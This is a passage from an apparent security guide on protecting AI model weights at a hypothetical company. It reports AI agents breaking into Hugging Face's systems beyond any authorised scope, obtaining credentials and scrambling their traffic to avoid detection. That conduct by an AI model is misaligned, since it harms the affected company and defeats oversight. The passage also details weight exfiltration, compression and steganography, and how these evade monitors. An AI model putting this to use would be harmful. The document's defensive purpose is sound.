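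Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. With the stolen Intel key they could sign attestations for programs running outside any enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's check for protected accelerators with an attestation from a different computer.

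The accelerator's enclave is therefore not an independent second defence. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the check as an Intel attestation combined with one from NVIDIA.

The chip makers consider these attacks outside what their products promise to prevent. Intel (2025) said that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and did not plan to list the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks as vulnerabilities. It recommended an extra integrity setting on some newer processors, which helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel took the same position on the DDR5 attack in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix.

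The companies stated these limits in advance, but many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust whoever runs the machine. Larkfield would be in the same position if it installed its model at a bank. A better fix needs new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for it is unrealistic. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted these attacks by changing the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

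An attacker might not have to enter Larkfield's data centre. They could buy a server with the right processor, extract its attestation key at home, and use the key to request Larkfield's weights. If the KMS accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor, the request could succeed. The attacker would still need a connection to the KMS and a copy of the encrypted files.

Larkfield can prevent this by giving the KMS a list of the processors in its own 50 hosts and having it accept no others. Chuang and colleagues describe such a list as one of the available defences. It takes little work, though staff have to update the list whenever they replace a server. They should also remove a processor from the list before selling it or sending it away for repair.

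The attacker would then have to tamper with one of the 50 machines. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, warns that maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. Two people should therefore be present whenever anyone opens a server.

A list of approved processors doesn't stop every attack on attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. If Larkfield used those processors, an intruder who had taken over an approved host might be able to extract the secret remotely. Larkfield should remove a processor model from the list when researchers find such a flaw and no reliable fix exists.

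### How many people should approve?

Larkfield appoints three custodians to approve changes to the KMS policy. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker controls any one custodian, through stolen credentials, bribery or threats. There is also a 5% chance that any one of them is unavailable when Larkfield needs an urgent change. If these events are independent, the results depend on how many custodians have to approve:

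| Approval rule | Chance of theft | Chance of an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of the three | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

"Theft" here means that the attacker can approve a malicious policy. They would still have to copy the weights out. For the two-person rule, the chance is that of controlling exactly two custodians plus that of controlling all three:

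3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The two-person rule seems best because it reduces both risks to less than 1%, but a shared identity provider would weaken it. Suppose all three custodians log in through the same provider, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls it. That attacker could approve anything, so the chance of theft rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725, or about 1.7%.

More than half of that risk now comes from the identity provider, so adding custodians would help little. Requiring three approvals out of five would reduce the custodians' part of the risk to 0.12%, but the total would still be about 1.1%. Giving each custodian a hardware security key that the KMS checks directly would be better, because it removes the shared login and brings the risk with two-person approval back to 0.73%.

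The custodians may have other things in common, such as a manager who can pressure all of them. An attacker who controls a custodian can also cause an outage by refusing to approve anything. Counting such refusals as unavailability raises the chance of an outage to 2.7% under the two-person rule and 26% when all three have to approve.

### Dual authorisation and split keys

Software usually enforces dual authorisation by waiting for a second approval before it acts. Anyone who can change the software can turn this rule off, as an attacker did with the protections on LiteLLM's release system.

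A split key doesn't depend on such a rule, because nobody has the whole key. Adi Shamir published a widely used method for splitting keys in 1979. In a simplified version for three people, the secret is the number 7, and Larkfield draws the line y = 7 + 3x. Each custodian gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two custodians can use their points to draw the line and find where it crosses the vertical axis, at 7. One custodian can't do this alone, because lines in every direction pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single point reveals nothing about the secret.

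The parts still have to be combined on some machine, and an attacker who controls that machine can take the complete key. Larkfield's plan for rebuilding a lost KMS therefore combines them only inside an attested enclave. Combining the parts takes time, so split keys suit rare jobs like that rebuild, but not the 50 hosts, which need to start without waiting for two people. Policy edits are less frequent than host starts, and the KMS could simply require two custodians' signatures for them.

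Thiergart and colleagues want two-person approval for important operations involving the most capable models or their keys. For operations on the weights, at least one approver must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The draft allows either split keys or an approval system. It also repeats advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to consider rotating approvers so that two people have less opportunity to conspire, and to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person could be dangerous.

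### Two suppliers in series

Thiergart and colleagues want paired encryption devices on links between sites, in line with the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". The two devices come from different suppliers, so if one has a flaw, the other still protects the data.

The order of the devices matters. In series, all traffic goes through both. In parallel, traffic can go through either, so one can take over if the other breaks. Suppose each device has a 5% chance of letting an attacker read its traffic and a 5% chance of breaking down:

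| Arrangement | Chance that an attacker can read traffic | Chance that the link goes down |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 5% | 5% |
| Two in parallel | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Two in series | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two parallel lines, each with two devices in series | 0.5% | 0.95% |

Two parallel lines reduce both risks, but they need four devices. Larkfield doesn't have a second site yet, so it doesn't need to buy them now.

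Using two enclave suppliers in parallel likewise protects the service but not the weights. If Larkfield ran half its hosts on Intel processors and half on AMD, a serious fault in one company's products would leave the other half running. But both halves would hold the weights, so a security flaw in either would be enough for an attacker to steal them.

Devices from two different companies might still use the same chip or the same encryption software, so Larkfield should ask the suppliers what is inside. NIST also warns that a mixture of products is more complicated to manage, which can lead to mistakes. Some parts may have no good second supplier, in which case Thiergart and colleagues recommend other protections, such as closer checks on the existing supplier.

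### Hardware that keeps custody of the weights

The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth in importance among possible security projects. The module would be special hardware to protect weights from theft or misuse. The experts ranked the use of enclaves and similar technology fourth.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a partial solution in which the KMS would release the decryption key directly to an accelerator, and the main processor would only pass along encrypted data. Breaking the main processor's enclave would then not expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators that can block the rest of the machine from accessing their memory, encrypt the connections between chips, and detect physical tampering.

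Current accelerators don't provide all of this. They also lack a defence against an attacker who combines several approved operations to leak data that no single operation would leak. Chip makers have to include the missing features before they finish a design, so buyers may wait years for them.

Such hardware would also make the chip maker a more important single point of failure. Someone who added a backdoor at the factory could bypass every other protection. Thiergart and colleagues suggest inspecting critical hardware and testing a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Those checks could find a security feature that doesn't work, but they might miss a well-hidden backdoor.

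### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it protects against | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual authorisation | One dishonest or hacked administrator | A shared login, or someone who can turn off the rule | Slower changes, and a second person on call |
| Split keys | Theft of one person's part of a key | An attacker on the machine that combines the parts | Slow recovery, and a risk of losing parts |
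| Two suppliers in series | A flaw in one supplier's product | A part that both products share | Twice the equipment, and more outages |
| Reproducible builds | An attack on one build system | Malicious source code or shared tools | Months of engineering |
| Moving the KMS | A stolen cloud account, or an untrustworthy provider | Mistakes in the new KMS, or an attack on its administrators or software | A lot of specialist work |
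| List of approved processors | A forged attestation from a machine elsewhere | Tampering with an approved machine | Keeping the list up to date |
| Hardware custody of weights | An attacker who controls the rest of the machine | A flaw or backdoor in the chip | Years of waiting |

Larkfield should start with the list of approved processors and two-person approval for policy edits, because both are quick to introduce. If an attacker who already has one custodian's access has only a 5% chance of getting a second approval, the overall chance of theft falls from 13.3% to 8.8%. Adding reproducible builds would reduce it to 6.3%. Larkfield can wait to build its own KMS, since a mistake there could do more harm than the cloud provider's KMS does now.

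These remedies also need protecting, because two-person approval adds an approval system and the list of processors adds a file that somebody can edit. Larkfield should therefore repeat the removal test after each change. If one administrator can both edit the list and reset the custodians' security keys, the company has created a new single point of failure.

Some single points of failure will remain whatever Larkfield does, because it can't make its own processors or check every transistor in the ones it buys. For each one it decides to accept, the threat model should record who accepted it, why, and what would make them reconsider, such as a new attack on a processor Larkfield uses.

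## Limiting how much data can leave

Every path in Larkfield's attack tree ends with somebody copying the weights out, which is slow because the files are so large. A typical answer from the model is a few kilobytes of text, while the serving copy is 1 TB, the size of several hundred million answers. Larkfield can therefore cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights, so that answers get through but copying the model is slow. The cap still works after an attacker has stolen credentials and taken over every serving host, as long as they can't change the cap.

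The time needed to copy a model is:

time = size of the model ÷ (compression × allowed rate)

Compression is how many times smaller the attacker can make the file before sending it. At 4 MB/s, Larkfield's 1 TB takes 2.9 days to leave uncompressed, 4.3 hours if the attacker shrinks it by a factor of 16, and 42 minutes by a factor of 100. These are minimum times because they assume the attacker uses the whole allowance and leaves nothing for customers, who would probably complain.

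### The case for upload limits

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the case for such limits in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. The strongest version limits the total data that leaves over the model's whole life, as well as the speed. If a service never sends out as much data as the weights contain, nobody can steal an uncompressed copy over the network. Greenblatt thought this might be possible for a company's best model, for four reasons:

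1. A company won't run its best model on vastly more tokens than it used for training, because at that point it should have spent more on training a better model. Greenblatt's upper estimate was 10 to 100 times as many.
2. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model sees about 20 tokens for each of its parameters.
3. Many of the tokens a model processes are ones it reads, such as prompts, and these don't have to leave.
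4. Compression could shrink the rest, perhaps to 0.1 bits per token.

Suppose a company trains a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, and the model then generates another 20 trillion for customers. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, that output would take up 250 GB, a quarter of the size of Larkfield's serving copy. As ordinary text at about four bytes per token, it would take up 80 TB. The strong version therefore depends on very good compression. It also works poorly for cheaper models, which companies train for longer than the rule suggests and then run far more.

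Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, guessed that there was a 25% chance that limiting outgoing data could cheaply force attackers to get past a data centre's physical security. He put the chance that limits would be a useful defence, even if they couldn't guarantee this, at 60%.

Anthropic adopted limits on outbound data in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards for its more capable models. It expected that "over time" the limits would become low enough to make it very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed, which implies that the first limits were not that low. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic designed the ASL-3 security measures for attackers other than states.

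Thiergart and colleagues want a hardware cap as a defence against states. This defence depends on the protected model being much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. If it isn't, they say, a company needs other controls.

### How small a thief can make the weights

Companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run, but their compressed models have to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights much further and repair the damage later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tests how much further. Its method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. It then does the same with the remaining errors, up to four times. After decompression, the model is trained a little more to recover its abilities.

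They tested two small models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% |

The paper's figure of 16-times compression comes from the smaller model at 1.15 bits per weight, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. Repairing that model used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits, but its repair used only 50 million tokens, so the comparison can't show whether larger models are harder to compress.

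The evidence for compression by a factor of 100 is weaker. When the researchers compressed Llama-3-70B by a factor of 160, to 0.1 bits per weight, the numbers stayed close to the originals. But they didn't fully test the compressed model, so nobody knows how well it would work.

Both figures start from 16-bit weights, but Larkfield's serving copy already uses eight bits per weight. At 1.15 bits per weight, the copy would be about a seventh of its current size, or 144 GB, and would take ten hours to send out at 4 MB/s. Compressing it 16-fold would leave half a bit per weight, and at that level the small Qwen model was clearly worse. Larkfield can still cautiously plan for 16-fold compression, because compression methods will probably improve.

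The researchers also tried three defences:

- Making the weights harder to compress. They trained a model to have less repetition in its weights, which raised the cost of compression by only 3–10%.
- Changing the weights regularly in ways that don't affect the answers, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. An attacker can undo much of this with standard mathematics. The researchers recovered a single layer cheaply, but found a whole model much harder.
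- Hiding a watermark in the weights that records where and when the company made that copy. The mark survived a short period of further training, but the researchers didn't test it against someone trying to remove it.

The watermark was cheap and worked best, but it can only help a company trace a theft afterwards. Larkfield could give each of its 50 hosts a differently marked copy, so that it could tell which host a leaked copy came from.

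### Making the answers smaller

Companies can also compress the model's answers. In Greenblatt's design, an inner data centre holds the valuable model, and an outer one handles customer requests. Both have a copy of a weaker model that the company could tolerate losing. The weaker model predicts each token of the answer, and the inner data centre sends only the information needed to correct its predictions. A token to which the weaker model gives a very high probability takes almost no data to send.

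Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how well this works:

| Method | Compressed size as a share of the original | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| A general weak model predicts the answer | 18% | The exact answer |
| A weak model adapted to the topic predicts it | 9% | The exact answer |
| The strong model rewrites its answer briefly first | 3–4% | A shorter answer |
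| The strong model answers ten yes/no questions | 0.06–0.4% | An answer by the weaker model |

The 9% is relative to a list of token numbers at about 15 to 17 bits each, which is already roughly half the size of ordinary text. This compression would therefore make Larkfield's text answers about 20 times smaller.

The yes/no method is less impressive than it looks from its ratio. The weaker model wrote an answer, asked the stronger model ten yes/no questions about it and then revised it. Of the problems that only the stronger model had got right at first, the weaker model then solved 23–72% in the easier sets and 7–38% in the harder ones. But much of the improvement came from the weaker model checking its own work. On one set of maths problems, it corrected 23% of its wrong answers with the stronger model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. The stronger model could also see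 the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in a real service.

Exact compression also requires both data centres to calculate the same probabilities, and a tiny rounding difference can scramble the rest of an answer. Larkfield could add a short checksum to each answer and resend any that fail, but this would use some of its allowance.

### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

Even if the company blocks all outgoing data that doesn't look like an answer, an attacker who controls a serving host can hide the weights inside answers, a technique called steganography. The attacker could encode each bit by choosing between two equally suitable words, one meaning 0 and the other 1, and collect the answers through customer accounts.

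*Aggressive Compression* estimates how fast this could work against a service with 100 million daily users. It assumes that the thief controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them. The model has 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, or 3.6 TB. These assumptions give the following times:

| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
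| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A company that offers voice or video should therefore produce it on separate machines, so that the machines holding its language model send out only text.

It can also check the text. A language model normally chooses each token at random, giving likelier tokens a better chance, and a number called a seed determines the random choices. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed this procedure:

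1. The company logs each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the answers at random.
3. It feeds each prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have produced at every position.
4. It flags tokens that don't match, unless a small rounding difference between machines could explain them.

Checking an answer is several times faster than writing it, because the server can process all the tokens at once. On one model with 30 billion parameters, the method left a thief less than 0.5% of the answer's capacity for hidden data. For a 1 TB model behind a service that sends out 1 TB a day, that would extend a theft from about a day to more than 200 days. But this calculation assumes the weights can't be compressed. Compressing them by a factor of 16 would cut the 200 days to about 12, and a factor of 100 would cut them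 to two.

The method also assumes that the attacker can't alter the log, predict which answers the server will check, or send signals another way, such as through the timing of messages. The checking server needs the weights too, so Larkfield would have to add it to the map as another place they could be stolen from. Larkfield could isolate the server almost completely, because it only has to send out an alarm.

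Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that the 2025 test works poorly as an alarm on its own. The earlier paper had left companies to decide how to combine suspicious tokens. When the researchers raised an alarm at the first token in the most serious category, almost every series of 250 honest answers triggered it, and it missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed.

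The paper's own test adds up weak evidence over many answers and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. It caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed did better, because they could choose to hide data only where an honest mismatch was plausible. On one model, the test never caught them within 250 answers, even when they hid 0.03 bits per token.

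If Larkfield writes 150,000 tokens a second and each carries 0.03 bits, copying a 1 TB model would take more than 50 years. Compressing the model 16-fold would cut this to about three and a half years, by which time the model would probably be out of date. Compressing it 100-fold would cut it to about seven months, so stealing it might still be worthwhile. Larkfield should also keep seeds secret from the serving software where it can, although the software normally needs them to choose tokens.

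### Choosing a limit for Larkfield

Larkfield chose 4 MB/s because it was slightly more than its systems were already sending. A better method is to measure what leaves, work out how much of it could stay inside, and set the cap just above the rest. Suppose the busiest hour looks like this:

| Outgoing data | Now | After changes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to customers | 0.6 MB/s | 0.1 MB/s, compressed |
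| The model's hidden reasoning | 1.4 MB/s | None |
| Logs and monitoring data | 0.8 MB/s | 0.1 MB/s, summarised inside |
| Researchers' results | 0.4 MB/s | 0.1 MB/s, analysed inside |
| Total | 3.2 MB/s | 0.3 MB/s |

Most of the reduction in outgoing data comes from keeping data inside rather than compressing it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning from its responses before they leave. Greenblatt adds that if the model writes several answers and picks the best, only that one needs to leave. The company should store the rest inside and have another model monitor them.

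A cap of 0.4 MB/s leaves some room for busy days. The table shows how long a thief would need at each cap:

| Cap | Uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 MB/s | 2.9 days | 4.3 hours | 42 minutes |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 17 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 0.4 MB/s | 29 days | 43 hours | 6.9 hours |

Larkfield can't use the strong version of Greenblatt's argument. At 0.1 MB/s, its compressed answers alone would total about 3 TB in a year, three times the size of the serving copy. Larkfield's cap can only slow a theft, so the right level depends on how quickly staff would notice one.

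The attack tree put a thief's chance of copying the weights out without being stopped at 40%. If copying takes 2.9 days, this implies that staff have a 27% chance of stopping the theft each day. A thief who compresses the weights by a factor of 16 needs only 4.3 hours, so the chance of finishing without being stopped rises to 94%. That would increase the overall chance of theft from 13.3% to 31%. The team's original estimate didn't account for compression.

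Lowering the cap to 0.4 MB/s reduces the overall chance to about 19%. Larkfield could return to 13.3% by lowering the cap to 0.25 MB/s, but that is less than it needs at busy times. It could also get there by improving its monitoring until staff have a 40% chance each day of stopping a theft, which seems more practical. These figures assume that the daily chance is the same for fast and slow thefts, but a thief who uses the whole allowance should be easier to notice, and Larkfield could set an automatic alarm for that.

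The cap has to apply to all the machines together. If each of the 50 hosts had its own allowance of 0.4 MB/s, they could send 20 MB/s in total, and an uncompressed copy of the weights could leave in 14 hours. The limiter is a single point of failure, so it should run on a separate device that the hosts can't control and that has its own administrators. Greenblatt suggests using cables that physically can't carry data out faster than the cap, and splitting the optical signal so that two independent systems can count what leaves. Cables that carry data only inwards could handle prompts and software updates.

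Larkfield then has to test the cap, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend doing regularly. It could put 10 GB of random data, which compression can't shrink, on a test host and ask a security team to get it out by any network route. At 0.4 MB/s the transfer should take at least 6.9 hours, and if it takes less, some route avoids the cap. The team should also try sending from several hosts at once and restarting the limiter halfway through, in case its counter resets. The time staff take to notice the test can replace the 27% guess.

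### What a cap doesn't stop

A fingernail-sized memory card can hold Larkfield's serving copy. Greenblatt proposes a building with one entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and staff work in groups that watch each other. He admits that scanners could miss an unusual storage device. Smaller companies could start by disabling the ports on their servers and destroying old drives on site.

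An attacker could also bypass the limiter by reading the weights directly from an accelerator's memory, for example with a device attached inside the server or from a neighbouring machine in a shared data centre. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) tries to make such a copy useless by scattering the weights around the memory. The serving software keeps a record of where each piece is, but the attacker sees only disordered pieces. The researchers rebuilt up to 11 GB of an unprotected model from copied memory in about eight hours, but couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in the same time when the weights were scattered. Occasional scattering had no measurable effect on the speed of answers.

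CloakLM assumes that the serving host is trustworthy. An attacker who has taken over the host can read the record and put the pieces back in order, so CloakLM can't replace the cap. The researchers tested it against attacks designed for ordinary memory layouts, so an attacker who expected the scattering might do better. CloakLM makes most sense for a company that rents machines in somebody else's data centre.

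Any cap that allows a useful service also lets small secrets out quickly. At 0.4 MB/s, a 32-byte decryption key takes less than a thousandth of a second and a 100 MB adapter takes about four minutes. Checking answers doesn't solve this either. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues failed to detect data hidden at 0.03 bits per token on one model. At that rate, a thief could hide the whole key in about 8,500 tokens, or some 30 answers of the length in their tests. If the encrypted weights are on a storage system outside the cap, the thief needs to get only the key past it. Larkfield should put its encrypted files and their backups behind the cap too.

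An attacker who controls the hosts can also use the model where it is. A limit on outgoing data doesn't prevent this, because the answers the attacker receives are as small as any other user's. Greenblatt considers this much less serious than theft, though it could still cause great harm.

The most difficult exception is a company's own need to move weights. At 0.4 MB/s, Larkfield would need 29 days to send a new 1 TB version from its training cluster to its serving hosts. If it opens a faster connection, a thief may be able to use that too. New versions are infrequent, so Larkfield could carry them between the two systems on encrypted drives and have the KMS release the key only to an approved enclave at the receiving end. Two people should approve and accompany each delivery, and somebody should count the drives when they come back. Training across two sites would need a fast link that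 bypasses the cap, because couriers are too slow for it.

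## Testing the threat model and keeping it current

Larkfield's security team has made many predictions, including that the KMS won't release a key to old software and that staff have a 27% chance each day of stopping a theft. Each prediction needs a test that it could fail. The team should write down the pass condition before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to accept a near miss. An intrusion in July 2026 gives some idea of how demanding these conditions need to be.

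### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent system broke into part of the company's production systems without a person directing it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI confirmed the agents were models it was testing. They were searching for the answers to a test of their hacking ability.

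The agents got in through a system that processes the datasets people upload. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's conclusion that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, which seemed to contain test problems and solutions. The agents also read search records. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models, datasets or software.

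The agents' credentials gave them access to much more than that. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes four that Larkfield can learn from:

| Credential | What it opened | What Larkfield should check |
|---|---|---|
| A shared account that connected internal systems | Administrator rights on several clusters, because of a configuration mistake | Every account with full administrator rights has a written reason for them |
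| A key that signs identity tokens | New, valid tokens whenever the agents needed them | No ordinary program can read a signing key |
| A key to the private network | A network of 181 devices | No machine that opens outside files holds such a key |
| The credentials of a GitHub app | Permission to change source code | Apps that only need to read code can't change it |

Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked on 20 July for help revoking credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already revoked them.

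The company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the intrusion. But the recorded actions span about 108 hours, from 9 to 13 July, though the earliest were on other companies' systems. Rob Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), writes on the website of the training organisation SANS that each early probe was too minor to trigger an escalation. According to noze, several security tools produced warnings, but the company's systems didn't give them high enough priority.

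To find out what had happened, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used and matched them with its own logs, which gave a record of about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face said reconstructing them by hand was "impractical", according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. The company first tried leading AI models through their providers' services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the attack data. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines, and finished in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the exposed credentials inside the company.

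The agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets that Hugging Face recovered after decoding the traffic. A company that stopped after the plain search would have left many stolen credentials working.

Afterwards, Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It also blocked programs there from reaching the cloud service that issues a machine's credentials. Serious alerts now page somebody within minutes, any day of the week. Lee says the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because staff couldn't tell harmless test code left by the agents from software designed to hide an intruder.

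The case shows that Larkfield's map is missing the program that opens outside datasets before training. Adding it brings the total to twelve components and adds six STRIDE questions. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to keep outside data in an isolated area until automated checks and a person have reviewed it. They admit that no current method reliably detects malicious content from a skilled attacker, so the program that opens the data shouldn't hold valuable credentials.

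### Faster attackers

The agents' busiest day was Saturday 11 July, when they took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds. Most of their actions over the whole attack failed, but an automated attacker can keep trying. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. An alarm triggered only by damage would have missed those commands.

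By 19:53 on 11 July, the agents had full control of a machine in one of Hugging Face's clusters. Their last recorded action was about 42 hours later, after the security team had cut off network access. A thief with 42 hours at Larkfield would narrowly fail to get the serving copy out, because sending it compressed 16-fold takes 43 hours at the new cap of 0.4 MB/s.

Many companies take much longer to notice an intruder. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on the security company's investigations in 2025, gives a median of 14 days between a break-in and its discovery, up from 11. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, that would be about 5% a day:

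1 − 0.5^(1/14) ≈ 0.048

Using this figure instead of Larkfield's 27% would raise the estimated overall chance of theft, with the new cap and 16-fold compression, from 19% to 30%. The comparison is rough, because Mandiant investigates all kinds of break-ins and a large upload should be easier to notice than a quiet intruder. But Larkfield will have no evidence for its 27% until it runs some tests.

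Attackers have also become faster at exploiting software flaws. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time to exploit a flaw was 63 days in 2018 and has since become negative. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* puts it at minus seven days, which means that attackers exploit a flaw on average a week before a fix is available. Installing updates quickly is still worthwhile, but Larkfield can't rely on it to keep attackers out. The Help Net Security article also reports that attackers took 22 seconds to pass their access on to someone else, so staff responding to an alert may be dealing with a different and more capable group.

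RAND's attacker classes need revising too, because they are based on the people, time and money an operation requires. The attack on Hugging Face took days and involved no human hackers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part, though an agent isn't equivalent to a person. In 2024 RAND expected seven attack vectors to change very rapidly, but these did not include zero-days or expanding access already gained, both of which the agents used.

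Larkfield should therefore assume that an OC3 attacker can now do some of what required OC4 in 2024. Exploiting known flaws that lack a full patch, using zero-days at scale and targeting less secure copies of the weights all depend mostly on patient, skilled work at a computer. RAND gave these three vectors a better than 60% chance of success only from OC4 upwards. Bribery and armed break-ins still need people, so the old scores are probably a better guide to those.

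It is harder to say whether a lone amateur could run such an attack. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards and said the models used substantial computing power. Better models may need less. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, which had reached the company's critical threshold for autonomous, sophisticated cyberattacks.

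### Tests and pass conditions

| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Use a decoy credential at an unannounced time | Someone isolates the machine it came from within 15 minutes |
| Revoke a real credential | Within 15 minutes, the credential and everything it created stop working, and nothing unexpected breaks |
| Restart every component in a test copy of the system | The KMS releases one key to each approved enclave that starts, and none to anything else |
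| Disable each suspected single point of failure, then give a tester control of it | The system fails in the way the map predicts, and the tester can't get the dummy weights |
| Send dummy weights out | No route is faster than the cap, and staff stop the transfer within an hour |
| Investigate a practice attack | The team finds every exposed credential within a day |

A thief could send out only 360 MB in 15 minutes at the new cap. But editing a key policy takes seconds, so a quick response doesn't replace two-person approval. Some tests should take place at night and at weekends. Lee recommends using decoys widely, including fake accounts and whole fake clusters, because AI agents can't easily tell them from real ones.

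Passing one test is weak evidence of reliability, because staff who respond in time on only 80% of occasions will usually pass it. They would pass 14 in a row only about 4% of the time, so 14 straight passes are good evidence that the true rate is above 80%. Equally good evidence of a rate above 95% would take 59 straight passes. Larkfield can use a script to test the automatic alert that many times. Testing staff twice a month would take seven months to reach 14 passes, and the team should restart the count after any failure.

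**Revocation.** Larkfield already practises revoking credentials once a month. An unexpected breakage now also counts as a failure, even if the old credential no longer works, because it means some program depended on that credential without anyone having recorded it.

For restart tests, the test copy needs its own KMS, dummy weights and a different key for each file, so that the log records exactly which keys the KMS released. The team restarts each of the twelve components alone, then each of the 66 possible pairs, because some faults appear only in combination, such as when the KMS restarts while the logging system is down. It then repeats the host restarts with version 12 of the enclave software, which should get no key. If five hosts start and the log records six releases, something that isn't on the map has obtained a key. The team should also check that the outbound allowance starts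 empty after each restart.

A test copy is useful only if its settings match those of the real system. Before each round of testing, the team should compare the key policies and lists of approved software on both systems, because a difference could hide the mistake that the test is meant to find.

**Single points of failure.** Switching a component off tests only what happens in an outage. To test for theft, Larkfield can give a tester full control of the component in the test copy and a week to try to obtain the dummy weights. A tester who controls the identity provider, for example, should be able to log in as any employee but not approve a KMS policy edit, because that requires two custodians' hardware keys. This kind of test might have shown Hugging Face how much its shared account could do.

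**Dummy weights.** Larkfield's planned upload test of its outbound cap should include services that staff use every day. The agents at Hugging Face sent data through ordinary public websites and Hugging Face datasets, and such traffic rarely looks suspicious. The tester should also try uploading slowly. At a tenth of the cap, a thief would need 18 days to send a copy compressed 16-fold, which gives staff longer to notice but makes the traffic harder to spot.

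The results can replace guesses in the attack tree. If staff stop eight out of ten test transfers in time, the estimated chance of copying the weights out is 20%, and the overall chance of theft is about 6.6%. Ten tests are too few for a precise figure, so the team should also calculate the overall chance using 10% and 50%.

In the practice attack, a tester places 20 harmless credentials on a test machine and sends them out in compressed, scrambled form. The investigators aren't told how many there are. A plain search as effective as Hugging Face's would find five. Larkfield should do the analysis with a model on its own machines, to learn before an emergency whether the model is good enough. The team could also work through Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a public replay of the intrusion in nine phases, and note where its own alarms would have gone off.

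### When to review the threat model

Some changes should trigger a review before they take effect:

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New site | Who can enter, how the sites are connected, and whether two separate caps now allow twice as much data out |
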